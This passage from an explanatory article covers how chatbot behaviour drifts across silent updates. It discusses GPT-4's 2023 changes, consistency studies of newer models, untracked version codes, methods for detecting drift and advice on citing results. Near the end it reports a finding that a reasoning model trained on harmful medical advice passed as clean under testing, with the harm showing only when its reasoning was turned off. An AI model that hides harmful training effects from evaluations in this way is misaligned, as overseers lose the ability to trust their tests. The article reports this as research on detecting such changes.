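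The happy-number test is better evidence that the March version could calculate. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short range. In March it was right 27.0% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 83.6% of the time with it. A fixed guess cannot easily explain such a large gain.

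Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the original prime test could not show a loss of ability, but their claim that the model merely guessed was too strong, at least for the later tests. Chen and colleagues established that identical prompts produced much worse answers to some questions in June. They did not show that GPT-4 could no longer do the calculations, because it usually did not attempt them. The critics' general argument does not prove that its abilities were intact either, since later training had lowered some of InstructGPT's test scores.

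In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor still saw no evidence that capabilities had been lost, but said users needed slightly different prompts to bring them out. OpenAI had acknowledged in July that an update could worsen performance on some tasks even if most measures improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

### Why a change in behaviour matters

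A chatbot's ability is of little use to someone whose usual prompt no longer brings it out. People often find a good prompt by trial and error, and an update can force them to start again. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that people have to write their prompts differently after such a change. If an update adds formatting around code, a person reading it in a chat window can ignore the formatting, but a program that expects only code may stop working.

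An update can also fix such a program. Chen and colleagues tested software that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and combine facts from several articles. In March, for example, GPT-4 correctly found that two people were both Democrats, but the software rejected the response because its format was wrong. The share of responses that exactly matched the correct answer rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June.

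Developers could choose between the March and June versions for a time, but ChatGPT users had no such choice and could easily miss the update.

### Consistency and updates since 2025

Newer models are more consistent, but they still change their answers. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested models on 541 tasks with requirements that software could check, such as a minimum number of words. They wrote nine variants of each task. Three only reworded it, three added a harmless extra requirement, and three changed a detail, such as asking for about 450 words instead of at least 400.

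| | GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original task passed | 61.6% | 95.9% |
| Original and three rewordings all passed | 48.4% | 90.4% |
| All ten versions passed | 27.9% | 78.4% |

GPT-5's score fell by 18.3% relative to its original score, compared with 54.7% for GPT-3.5. A single failure among ten versions of a prompt counted against the model, so the drop doesn't measure how many more individual prompts it failed. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten only about 66% of the time. Rewording alone had a much smaller effect.

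Random variation has not disappeared either. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) ran GPT-5 three times on two sets of logic problems at a temperature of 1. The model gave the same answer all three times on 93.6% of problems in one set and 82.0% in the other. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered consistently on 86.6% of 350 groups of related logic questions. It did worst on nested negations, answering consistently half the time.

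Companies still change models without renaming them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested a ChatGPT-5 model twice under the same name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Even a model name that includes a date may not identify a fixed system. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded the code that OpenAI attaches to a response to identify the system behind it. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and even the most stable dated version returned its most common code only 18.8% of the time. An outsider therefore could not use the code to confirm that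 a system was the same as before. The results do not show how often the models' behaviour changed, because a new code may reflect a hardware or software change that has no effect on the answers.

Researchers have developed several ways to detect such changes:

- *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) monitors prompts on which a model is close to switching between outputs, so a small change in the model is easier to notice. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that needs only the model's responses.
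- *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that businesses test each update on their own tasks before relying on it, because a model's maker cannot anticipate every use.
- Kaplan first compares two sets of responses from an unchanged model to measure random variation, then makes changes of known strength to see how small a shift the test can detect. On two small open models, it reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

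Kaplan also found that a test can miss a change in a model that reasons before it answers. After training on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, one model behaved much like a version trained only on correct advice. The effects of the harmful training appeared when the model's reasoning was switched off.

### How to cite a 2023 result on "ChatGPT"

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 got worse at recognising prime numbers while GPT-3.5 improved, so their results do not support a general claim that ChatGPT cannot do this. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly classified 51.1% of 1,000 numbers as prime or composite when asked through the API, at a temperature of 0.1, to think step by step.

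Besides the version, date and prompt, a citation should give the temperature and the number of attempts where known. It should also specify whether the researchers used the website or the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that the two can differ in hidden instructions, tools and safety filters, even when they use the same underlying model.

If the original version is no longer available, repeating the test on a current model cannot show whether the 2023 result was right. A small difference between two studies is weak evidence that a chatbot got better or worse unless the researchers measured how much its answers varied when it had not been updated. A finding that holds across several versions and question wordings, such as the tendency to invent references, is a safer basis for a general claim about early chatbots.
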